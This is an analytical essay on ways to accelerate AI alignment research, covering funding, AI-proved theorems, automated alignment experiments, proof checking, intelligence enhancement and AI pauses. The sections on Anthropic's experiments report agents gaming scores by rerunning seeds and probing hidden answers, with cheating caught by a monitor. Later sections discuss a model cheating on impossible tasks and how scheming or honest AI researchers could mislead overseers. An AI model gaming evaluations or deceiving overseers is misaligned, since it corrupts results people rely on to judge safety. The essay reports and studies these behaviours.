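The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, spreads its money across many projects rather than concentrating it in a few groups, and offers researchers up to £1 million each. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, to projects in eight countries, and put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution's founders, some of whom ran the fund, call it a £30 million project. If the full £27 million went to those 60 projects, each would get an average of £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two.

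Funding for this kind of work has grown very fast. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has promised up to thirteen times as much to Resolution alone. That maximum is more than four times what the Alignment Project divided among its first 60 projects.

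Which is the better way to spend it? Say that one organisation with the whole budget would have a 10% chance of success. Ten independent groups with a tenth of the money each would match it if each had a chance $q$ such that

$$1 - (1-q)^{10} = 0.1,$$

which gives $q \approx 1.05\%$. Splitting the money is therefore better if a group with a tenth of the budget keeps more than about a tenth of the chance.

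A mathematician with an original idea needs a salary and uninterrupted time, and ten times the money probably wouldn't make her ten times as likely to succeed. For research that needs the newest models, good engineers and a great deal of computing, a tenth of the budget might leave no chance of success. Funders therefore have the most reason to spread money where nobody knows the right concepts, as in agent foundations, and to concentrate it where researchers have promising concepts and need to try them on large systems.

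The calculation also assumes the ten groups would fail for different reasons. Resolution's divisions will share a chief scientist, a funder and a belief in AI-assisted research, so a mistake about any one of these could make them all fail. Sixty grant-holders in eight countries are more independent, though a single fund chose them. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere, which helps a little.

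The whole field doesn't need to adopt a single arrangement, but I think the order matters. A funder who starts with many small groups can expand the ones that find something, whereas a funder who starts with a single large programme will have hired most of the available people before learning whether it was the right programme.

### Does the task need hundreds of exceptional people?

Some people think all of these groups are far too small. Benson-Tilsen guessed it would take many hundreds of people of very rare ability. Even the more hopeful commenter he was answering wanted a dozen people at each of a dozen universities, or 144 in all. Resolution hopes for at most 80 staff, and many of those will be engineers and managers.

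The objection is about the size of the field and leaves open the size of each group. The 144 researchers would work in teams of twelve. Small independent groups are a good way to employ hundreds of people if the field needs that many because most approaches will fail and nobody can tell which. If it needs that many because the theory has hundreds of parts that have to fit together, the researchers will have to talk to each other constantly, and something like Resolution's structure makes more sense.

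The number may also change as the work goes on. A small group that found the right concepts for alignment might, like Grothendieck, make the remaining work possible for many competent researchers who couldn't have started it. MIRI hoped to do this but didn't succeed with about twenty people. That is weak evidence that twenty is too few, since Soares's three possible explanations for this failure don't include a shortage of staff.

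Benson-Tilsen could accept all of this and still say that the first step is the one that needs hundreds of extraordinary minds. If he is right, better organisation won't be enough, because a funder also needs enough exceptional people to put in the same building. Even $160 million would add very little if the people who could use it well already work in the field.

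## Can AI systems do the theoretical work faster?

A shortage of exceptional theorists would matter less if AI systems could do their work. In 2026, AI systems became extremely good at proving theorems, which is a large part of that work.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first fairly famous problem resolved by a language model. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results in a single batch.

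OpenAI estimated that finding the ten solutions it announced in August took only about $2,000 of computing at its public prices, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The estimate leaves out the model's failed attempts at other major problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the ten problems to Fable, an Anthropic model, which solved five of them within a day.

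One of the ten was a favourite problem of the researcher Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years on it as a graduate student and proved a weaker result in 2016. The AI's proof starts where his paper stopped and adds techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably knew collectively. He guessed he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he couldn't see why anyone would have thought of the approach.

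On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations physicists use for the strong nuclear force are mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside physicists accepted it two weeks later. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The second half of the problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten thinks nobody has laid similar groundwork for that half, and he guesses that a proof is far off.

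Such guesses have a poor record. In mid-October Terence Tao suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might be solved around 2050. Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it five weeks later. In his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two lines of thought that worked in a simplified setting and found the right way to carry them over to the real problem, and Claude then went far beyond what he had done.

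### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

Each of these problems was a statement that somebody had already written down, but agent foundations has few such statements. For example, most of the difficulty in proving that a design is corrigible may lie in defining "corrigible".

Mathematicians call this side of their work theory building. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of subtracting three from two, which a calculator could not do before people had the concept of negative numbers. Nobody yet knows how much theory building Claude did for the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version used many familiar ideas, but Claude's proof seems at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell. *Human Mathematicians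 Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages, so finding out may take a while.

Even if Claude did invent new concepts, it could judge them by whether they helped to prove the hypothesis, but there is no such test for a proposed definition of a goal inside a learned system.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this could matter. Let $c$ be the share of the effort that AI does not speed up, and suppose it makes the rest $s$ times faster. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

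$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)/s}.$$

If forming concepts takes 30% of the effort and AI doesn't speed that part up, a century of work would still take at least 30 years, even if AI did everything else instantly. The maximum speedup is $1/0.3$, or about 3.3 times.

| Share of effort AI does not speed up | A century of work, if AI does the rest 10 times faster | If AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
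| 10% | 19 years | 10 years |
| 30% | 37 years | 30 years |
| 60% | 64 years | 60 years |
| 90% | 91 years | 90 years |

Nobody has measured this share for alignment. It is probably low for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which already has a precise conjecture and a series of problems to work on. It could be very high for someone still trying to define what an agent is.

A small improvement in forming concepts would save more time than a huge one in proving theorems. In the 30% case, with AI doing the rest ten times faster, the century shrinks to 37 years. Making the concept work three times faster as well would cut that to 17 years, while making the proofs instant would cut it only to 30.

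AI should speed up theoretical work somewhat, because people rarely think of the right definition straight away. They try one, work out its consequences, and try another if a consequence is absurd. AI can greatly speed up working out the consequences. Einstein ignored Besso's warning about his 1913 equations for two years. A modern physicist could ask an AI system to check such a warning the same day, and would find a full derivation harder to ignore than a friend's doubts.

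Some theorists think this misses the main difficulty. One wrote in a forum discussion in May 2026 that there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the dangers of AI, and that turning a philosophical problem into a mathematical one is usually most of the work. ARC would dispute the first claim, since it hopes that solving its mathematical problems will let people estimate how often a network does something catastrophic. The second claim is plausible for the four problems that recur in agent foundations.

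### Do a million researchers help?

The table also assumes that AI can speed up the rest of the work without limit. Companies can run many copies of a model, but Soares's argument about serial work applies to copies too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes a similar argument about research in general. Adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory won't double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

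Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, describes two limits on AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra computers allow more experiments at once but don't make any single one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and use each other's results. AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to give a large one-off gain, after which progress depends on how quickly people and AI systems find better ways to divide the work. If those ways improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, research keeps accelerating as standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, research accelerates more slowly or settles at a steady rate. He says hardly anyone has studied which is more likely.

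Copies of one model also tend to approach problems in similar ways. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied, because neural networks are easier to change than brains.

But unlike a crowd of human researchers, AI can also think faster. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces consists entirely of thinking, and an AI system as able as the best theorist thinks 30 times as fast. The AI would finish the piece in ten months, without dividing the work. If half of the 25 years went on experiments that can't be hurried, it would need about 13 years. So fast AI could help most with the slow, solitary theory that more people can't speed up, provided it can do that kind of thinking.

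### Nine agents and a score

Anthropic has tested AI systems on alignment research twice in 2026. The April experiment concerned a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence. A weak model teaches a stronger one, which is supposed to learn more than its teacher knows. The score is the fraction of the gap that the training recovers:

$$\frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{best possible strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

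If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a method that gets it to 70% scores 0.5.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

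The agents reached 0.97 partly because they could submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that some agents trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks.

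It is fairer to judge the methods by how well they work elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming, which is still about double the human result. The second-best worked on mathematics but made programming worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues attribute the small gain to their simple way of getting judgements out of the model, and they tried only one method. They also say that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

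The experiment gives some support to Trammell's worry about copies. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each agent a vague hint in a different direction was enough to prevent this.

### Ten failures and twenty-eight researchers

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety training. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour. Scores rose steadily for all ten behaviours, and overall the agents' methods closed much of the gap between the untrained model's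 score and a perfect one.

This design was harder to cheat. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the overall score was a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve on every test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one extra test per behaviour secret from them. The leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten of these secret tests. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

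Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose their own methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat theirs on all seven, usually within a working day. But the comparison favoured the AI, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new teams of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well.

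The training that produced the improvements also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. The check for lost abilities missed these drops because it could reliably detect only those of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The August team also got further with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a small example of a model helping to align its successor, which Leike's plan depends on. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that was used to score the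 result.

Both experiments concern problems that a machine can grade. Anthropic says it deliberately chose such a problem in April, because agents need a score to improve on and most alignment problems don't have one. The agents' great advantage was that they could try hundreds of ideas and drop the ones that scored badly. The same agents could just as easily produce hundreds of answers to the question of what a goal is inside a learned system, but they would have no score for deciding which to keep. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to teach strong ones could eventually be used to train AI systems to judge such answers. That would be a real advance, but the experiments haven't tested it.

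### Research that nobody can score

In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. They can check some work by whether it improves a number, as in both Anthropic experiments. Ordinary experimental science takes more judgement, because somebody has to interpret the results. But another experiment or a proof can settle many disputes, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating this kind of work. They can check what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, and he also includes the theory of agency.

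He thinks people are quite bad at judging conceptual research. Alignment provides some evidence for this, since people who know the field well disagree about whether logical induction was progress on alignment at all. If an AI system produced ten results of that quality, they would presumably disagree about those too.

Carlsmith is still cautiously hopeful. He doubts that people need major conceptual advances to build an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers, though he expects such advances to matter later, on the way to a safe superintelligence. So he would automate experimental research first, and use it to find better ways to judge conceptual work. For example, AI systems could run thousands of trials to see whether people judge arguments better after watching two AI systems debate them. He admits that these trials are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where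 there are no agreed answers to check the judgements against.

### How honest researchers could mislead everyone

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous successor is safe, even if the systems have no hidden aims. The paper leaves aside the obvious fear that they might sabotage the work on purpose.

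They start from the premise that the research has to estimate how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the system a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and detectors that read a model's internal activity, and judge how much these reveal about the system's aims.

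People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, for which they had no good evidence. An AI system trained on human approval will learn to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. It may also make mistakes that are strange to us. For example, an AI system doing research might save a secret test in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested, and a human reviewer might not think to check the name. As AI systems improve, they may also produce arguments that no human can follow, and more of them than anyone has time to read.

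The next step is about combining evidence, and it works even if every single study is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start out thinking the new system is as likely to be scheming as not. A safe system always passes a study, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the system passes ten independent studies, the chance that it is scheming falls to

$$\frac{(1/2)^{10}}{1 + (1/2)^{10}} \approx 0.1\%.$$

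Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems form their aims, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every time. The chance that it is scheming is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times (1/2)^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times (1/2)^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%,$$

which is about ninety times higher. Another thousand studies that relied on the same theory would leave it at 9%. AI researchers with the same training are especially likely to share an assumption like this, and it may be one that nobody has noticed.

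In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity, and their mistake had caused no deaths. With AI, people might release a system based on the first wrong estimate, before anyone corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that AI systems doing this research must be good at these judgements before anyone relies on them. Training them on tasks that people can check would help only if the skill carried over to tasks people can't check. Researchers could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods have no good way to combine these when their errors are correlated.

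Each step is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how often this would happen. Its weakest part is the claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones, for which there is little direct evidence. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, but people can still catch most errors of this sort fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a useful test, in which one team asks an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

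Chen and colleagues say their own experiment avoids the problem because benchmark scores determine whether a method works. That is true of each method, but somebody still has to judge whether the ten benchmarks cover what would make a superintelligence dangerous. They concede that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models.

### Can proofs do the checking?

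Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, is chief scientist of Resolution. Its founders argue that mathematics offers a partial solution because proofs filter out false progress. Unlike an essay, a proof can be checked by a computer, which will reject it if it is wrong, however persuasive it is.

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well this can work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that independent experts certified it within a day. They used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in a standard library, and other programs then checked the proof itself, so nobody had to understand it.

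This worked because mathematicians had agreed long ago on what the hypothesis says. Checking Yang–Mills took longer, partly because the five physicists had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the one the problem asks for. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but the computer never checked the argument in the paper.

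Suppose an AI system proved that a certain network will never deceive its users. Somebody would have to define "deceive" in terms of the numbers inside the network and its output text. If the definition left out misleading silence, the proof would still pass a computer check. People would have to study a few pages of definitions instead of millions of lines of argument. But those definitions are conceptual research, which Carlsmith says people are bad at judging, so proof-checking detects mistakes in reasoning much better than mistakes about what to prove.

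A forum post from May 2026, which predicted AI with almost superhuman mathematical ability by early 2027, argued that this ability should help safety more than it helps companies build stronger systems. Companies have made AI more capable with very little theory, by trying many things and keeping what worked. Safety needs methods that work every time, which trial and error can't guarantee. If AI makes guarantees easy to produce, safety researchers will gain something they badly need and that companies can mostly do without.

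A critic replied that much of this theory only seems harmless because the companies can't use it yet. A complete version of singular learning theory, for instance, might show developers how to train stronger models faster. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky made the broader point that the same methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Suppose that a theory of minds would take 30 years and superintelligence is 12 years away. If AI makes work on the theory 3.3 times faster, the theory arrives in about nine years, three years before superintelligence. But if the same AI also halves the time to superintelligence, the theory arrives three years after it.

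### How long would it take to check the textbook?

A commenter on "AGI Ruin" applied the checking problem to Yudkowsky's textbook from the future. The commenter supposed that the book was written by the least intelligent AI system that could write it in a year, and asked how many years someone as able as Yudkowsky would need to find out whether following it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it might be impossible.

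His critic then proposed an easier version. One copy of Yudkowsky writes an honest textbook, and an evil copy spends the same amount of time writing a false one. Yudkowsky receives one of the two books and has to become 90% sure which it is. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on what the evil copy wants. If it wants him to accept a particular kind of wrong solution, such as a design that hands the universe over to the evil copy, he might detect this in a book that took 200 years of work, but probably not in one that took 200,000. If the evil copy only wants him to accept a solution with some fatal mistake in it, he doubted that he could become 90% sure at all, or at least without spending as much time as the evil copy had.

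That answer assumes an author who is trying to deceive him. Bowkis and colleagues worry about an honest author who makes mistakes that readers tend to miss. Those mistakes should be easier to deal with, because nobody has chosen them to be fatal. A computer could also check all the proofs in the book within days, leaving the definitions and the claims that real AI systems fit them still to be checked.

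If checking those parts still took as long as a person would need to write them, humanity would gain little from AI writing the textbook in a year. A book that represented 200 years of Yudkowsky's work would need 200 years of checking by someone equally able. A hundred such people could do it in two years, but only if someone could find them and they could divide the work perfectly.

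## Would more able researchers or a longer pause make up the difference?

Some people who expect alignment to take generations would rather create more able researchers than search for them. Yudkowsky thinks a sane world would stop AI development and work on making people smarter. He thinks this has a chance of going right that building an extremely smart AI doesn't, because it starts from human minds, many of which are already kind. But in 2023 he called it a Hail Mary pass and doubted that genetically engineered people would arrive in time.

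Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, is more committed to it. He argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that a good outcome from AI probably depends on solving philosophical problems that are too hard for people alive now to solve in the time available, which he puts at some decades. He wants to create many people who are seven standard deviations above average in ability. That is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale, which has 15 points to a standard deviation. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that score by chance, so there is roughly a 1% chance that any of today's eight billion people has reached it. No test can measure IQ at that level, and he admits that IQ is a very imperfect measure of problem-solving ability.

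More able researchers might shorten the steps that have to be done one after another, which adding more researchers can't do. They might also be better at checking the conceptual work that AI systems produce.

### How much could biology add?

The mildest method is embryo selection. Parents who use IVF have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen cites scores that explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. Embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of the wider population, so choosing the best of $n$ embryos should raise IQ by an average of about

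$$15 \times \sqrt{0.12/2} \times m_n$$

points, where $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. With ten embryos $m_n$ is 1.54 and the gain is between five and six points. With a hundred it is only about nine. These figures are optimistic, because some of a score's predictive power comes from family circumstances that siblings share.

Benson-Tilsen therefore favours stronger forms of reprogenetics, which *New cause area* (2026) defines as biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. Scientists could edit many variants in a stem cell, or build a genome from the best chromosomes of several cells. They could also put cells repeatedly through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, in the laboratory and keep the highest-scoring cells each time. He calculates that ten standard deviations of selection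 on the score would raise IQ by at least a third as many standard deviations, or about 50 points. If scientists learn to induce meiosis in cells they can grow, he thinks repeated meiosis could achieve this in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

A gain of 50 points is less than half his target. It would give the child of average parents an IQ of about 150, which three or four million people already have. To reach 205 from an average starting point with the same amount of selection, scientists would need scores that explain about half the variation in IQ instead of an eighth. They could get closer by starting with exceptional parents, but nobody knows whether the effects of so many variants would still add up far outside the normal range.

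A cell develops into a healthy baby only if its DNA carries the right chemical marks, which control when genes are active. Scientists don't fully understand which marks are needed or how to produce them, and Benson-Tilsen regards this as the main bottleneck.

Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But scientists would have to change billions of cells instead of one, and many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood. His optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30–45 IQ points. That would bring a researcher who is already four standard deviations above average close to the target, if the method worked as well on someone who probably has many of the helpful variants already.

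### When would the first cohort start work?

Suppose scientists take ten years (an invented figure) to develop a safe method, and the first children are born in 2037. If they begin research between the ages of 20 and 25, they would start between 2057 and 2062. The wait for them to start is therefore up to about 35 years, and solving anything would take longer.

If ordinary researchers would need $W$ years to finish the work, and enhanced researchers take over after $B$ years and work $k$ times as fast, the total time is

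$$T = B + \frac{W-B}{k}.$$

With $B = 35$, a century of work would take about 68 years if the cohort were twice as fast as ordinary researchers, and 48 years if it were five times as fast. Fifty years of work would take 43 or 38 years. If the work takes only 30 years, roughly Yudkowsky's minimum, ordinary researchers would finish it before the cohort arrived. Enhancement therefore saves the most time if the pessimists are right about how long the work is, but it can't save any before about 2057.

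The cohort would also need to be large. If one child in twenty chose to work on alignment, it would take 10,000 children to produce 500 researchers, which would cost about $1 billion at Benson-Tilsen's estimated price. The others might become doctors or composers, or build more capable AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen discusses the worry that enhancement could increase the danger by creating more clever people who build misaligned systems. He also acknowledges that a baby can't consent, and that genetic engineering of children is the most politically contentious of the methods he considers.

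The biggest objection is time. Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026 that there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, when a child conceived today would be a few months old. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* spent several years on this kind of research before moving to alignment. They think germline engineering could do a lot over several generations, but that there isn't nearly enough time for even one.

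Supporters reply that nobody should be so confident that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or two. They add that because so few people work on enhancement, each extra person makes more difference. These are fair reasons to spend some money on it. But enhancing children will help only if superintelligence is more than thirty years away, or if somebody delays it that long.

### How much time do the proposed delays buy?

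Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was not satisfactory by January.

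The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modelled a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks dangerous capabilities would be postponed slightly longer than the model estimates.

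A waiting period would do more. Under this policy, a company that finishes a new frontier model must wait before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that policy stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

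In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz reprints the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the number of signatories later passed 1,300. The employees didn't ask anyone to slow down now, so the statement by itself gives researchers no extra time. It could still matter a great deal, because governments can't enforce a long delay without such tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

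The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how that halt would work and estimates how long smaller coalitions could pause before a competitor caught up.

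| Measure | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2–5 months |
| Pause by the United States alone | about 6 months |
| US–China pause without global enforcement | about 2 years |
| Plan A | until 2040 |
| MIRI's global halt | potentially decades |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing, but they differ so much that this hardly affects the comparison. Gaining thirty years would take more than 4,000 delays like Anthropic's. Plan A would be about long enough if alignment is 10% done and the field keeps growing by 20% a year, since the remaining work would then take about 13 years. Plan A would be far too short for Benson-Tilsen's children to grow up, because one born in 2037 would be three in 2040.

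A short pause would help some researchers much more than others. Christiano hopes to learn within a year if ARC's agenda is failing, so two extra years could let him try something else. Someone who is still looking for the right definition of an agent may have little to show after two years. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now wants AI companies to pause until alignment and security are much better, rather than for a fixed period.

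### Could a halt last for decades?

Under MIRI's proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Smaller runs above $10^{22}$ would need permission and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have a realistic chance of enforcing this because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them.

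Stopping people from having ideas is harder. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. If the ban slowed algorithmic improvement to 20% a year, a permitted training run after 30 years could still achieve what would take $1.2^{30}$, or about 240, times as much computing today. The coalition could lower the limit, but it would then have to monitor many more, smaller computers.

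Politics may end the halt sooner. If the halt has a chance $h$ of collapsing each year, it lasts $t$ years with probability $(1-h)^t$. At 2% a year, it has about a 49% chance of lasting the 35 years that an enhanced cohort might need, and a 13% chance of lasting a century. At 5% a year, the chances are 17% and less than 1%. A collapse could also be more dangerous than no halt, because computers would have become cheaper in the meantime and developers could suddenly train much larger models. MIRI's plan to track chips would reduce this danger only while somebody enforced it.

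A pause would need both the US and China, and at present neither government wants even a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for one in September 2026, President Trump refused and China's leadership dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and propose building the agreement in stages. The two governments have moved a little since Amodei's call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

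### What would a halt cost?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about this and thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

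The benefits that a halt would forgo are harder to dismiss. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI systems a halt prevents would have saved half of them, which is a generous assumption, a thirty-year halt would lead to 900 million deaths, equal to about 11% of the number of people alive today. To save more lives than that among people alive now, the halt would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 11 percentage points. Astral Codex Ten puts MIRI's apparent estimate of the danger at 95–99%, so MIRI could easily justify the halt on these numbers, provided that the extra time made alignment more likely to succeed. Dalrymple now puts the danger at 5–8%, so even removing it entirely would not be enough to justify the halt. He might still support it if he also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

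The loss from the halt would probably be smaller than this, because people could keep using existing AI. Semafor's *View* argues that current systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. But Scher and colleagues list other downsides, including losses for industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some added risk of authoritarian government.

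### What could researchers learn during a halt?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, but a halt would prevent anyone from watching AI systems become radically smarter. They think that without such observation, even three hundred years of theory might reach wrong conclusions.

One reply is that researchers have hardly begun to understand the systems they already have. MIRI's proposal would let them keep studying existing models and train small new ones. They might learn a lot from these, as Kepler did from Brahe's old measurements. But if the decisive evidence appears only in much more capable systems, researchers won't find it in present ones, however much they study them.

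The other reply is that Yudkowsky wants the halt mainly so that more able people can take over from today's researchers. These successors would have no superintelligence to observe either, so his plan depends on their being able to recognise a wrong theory from less evidence than today's researchers would need. Einstein developed general relativity with few new observations, but he could check it against the known drift in Mercury's orbit. Nobody has yet identified a measurement on existing AI models that could test a theory of superintelligent minds in the same way.
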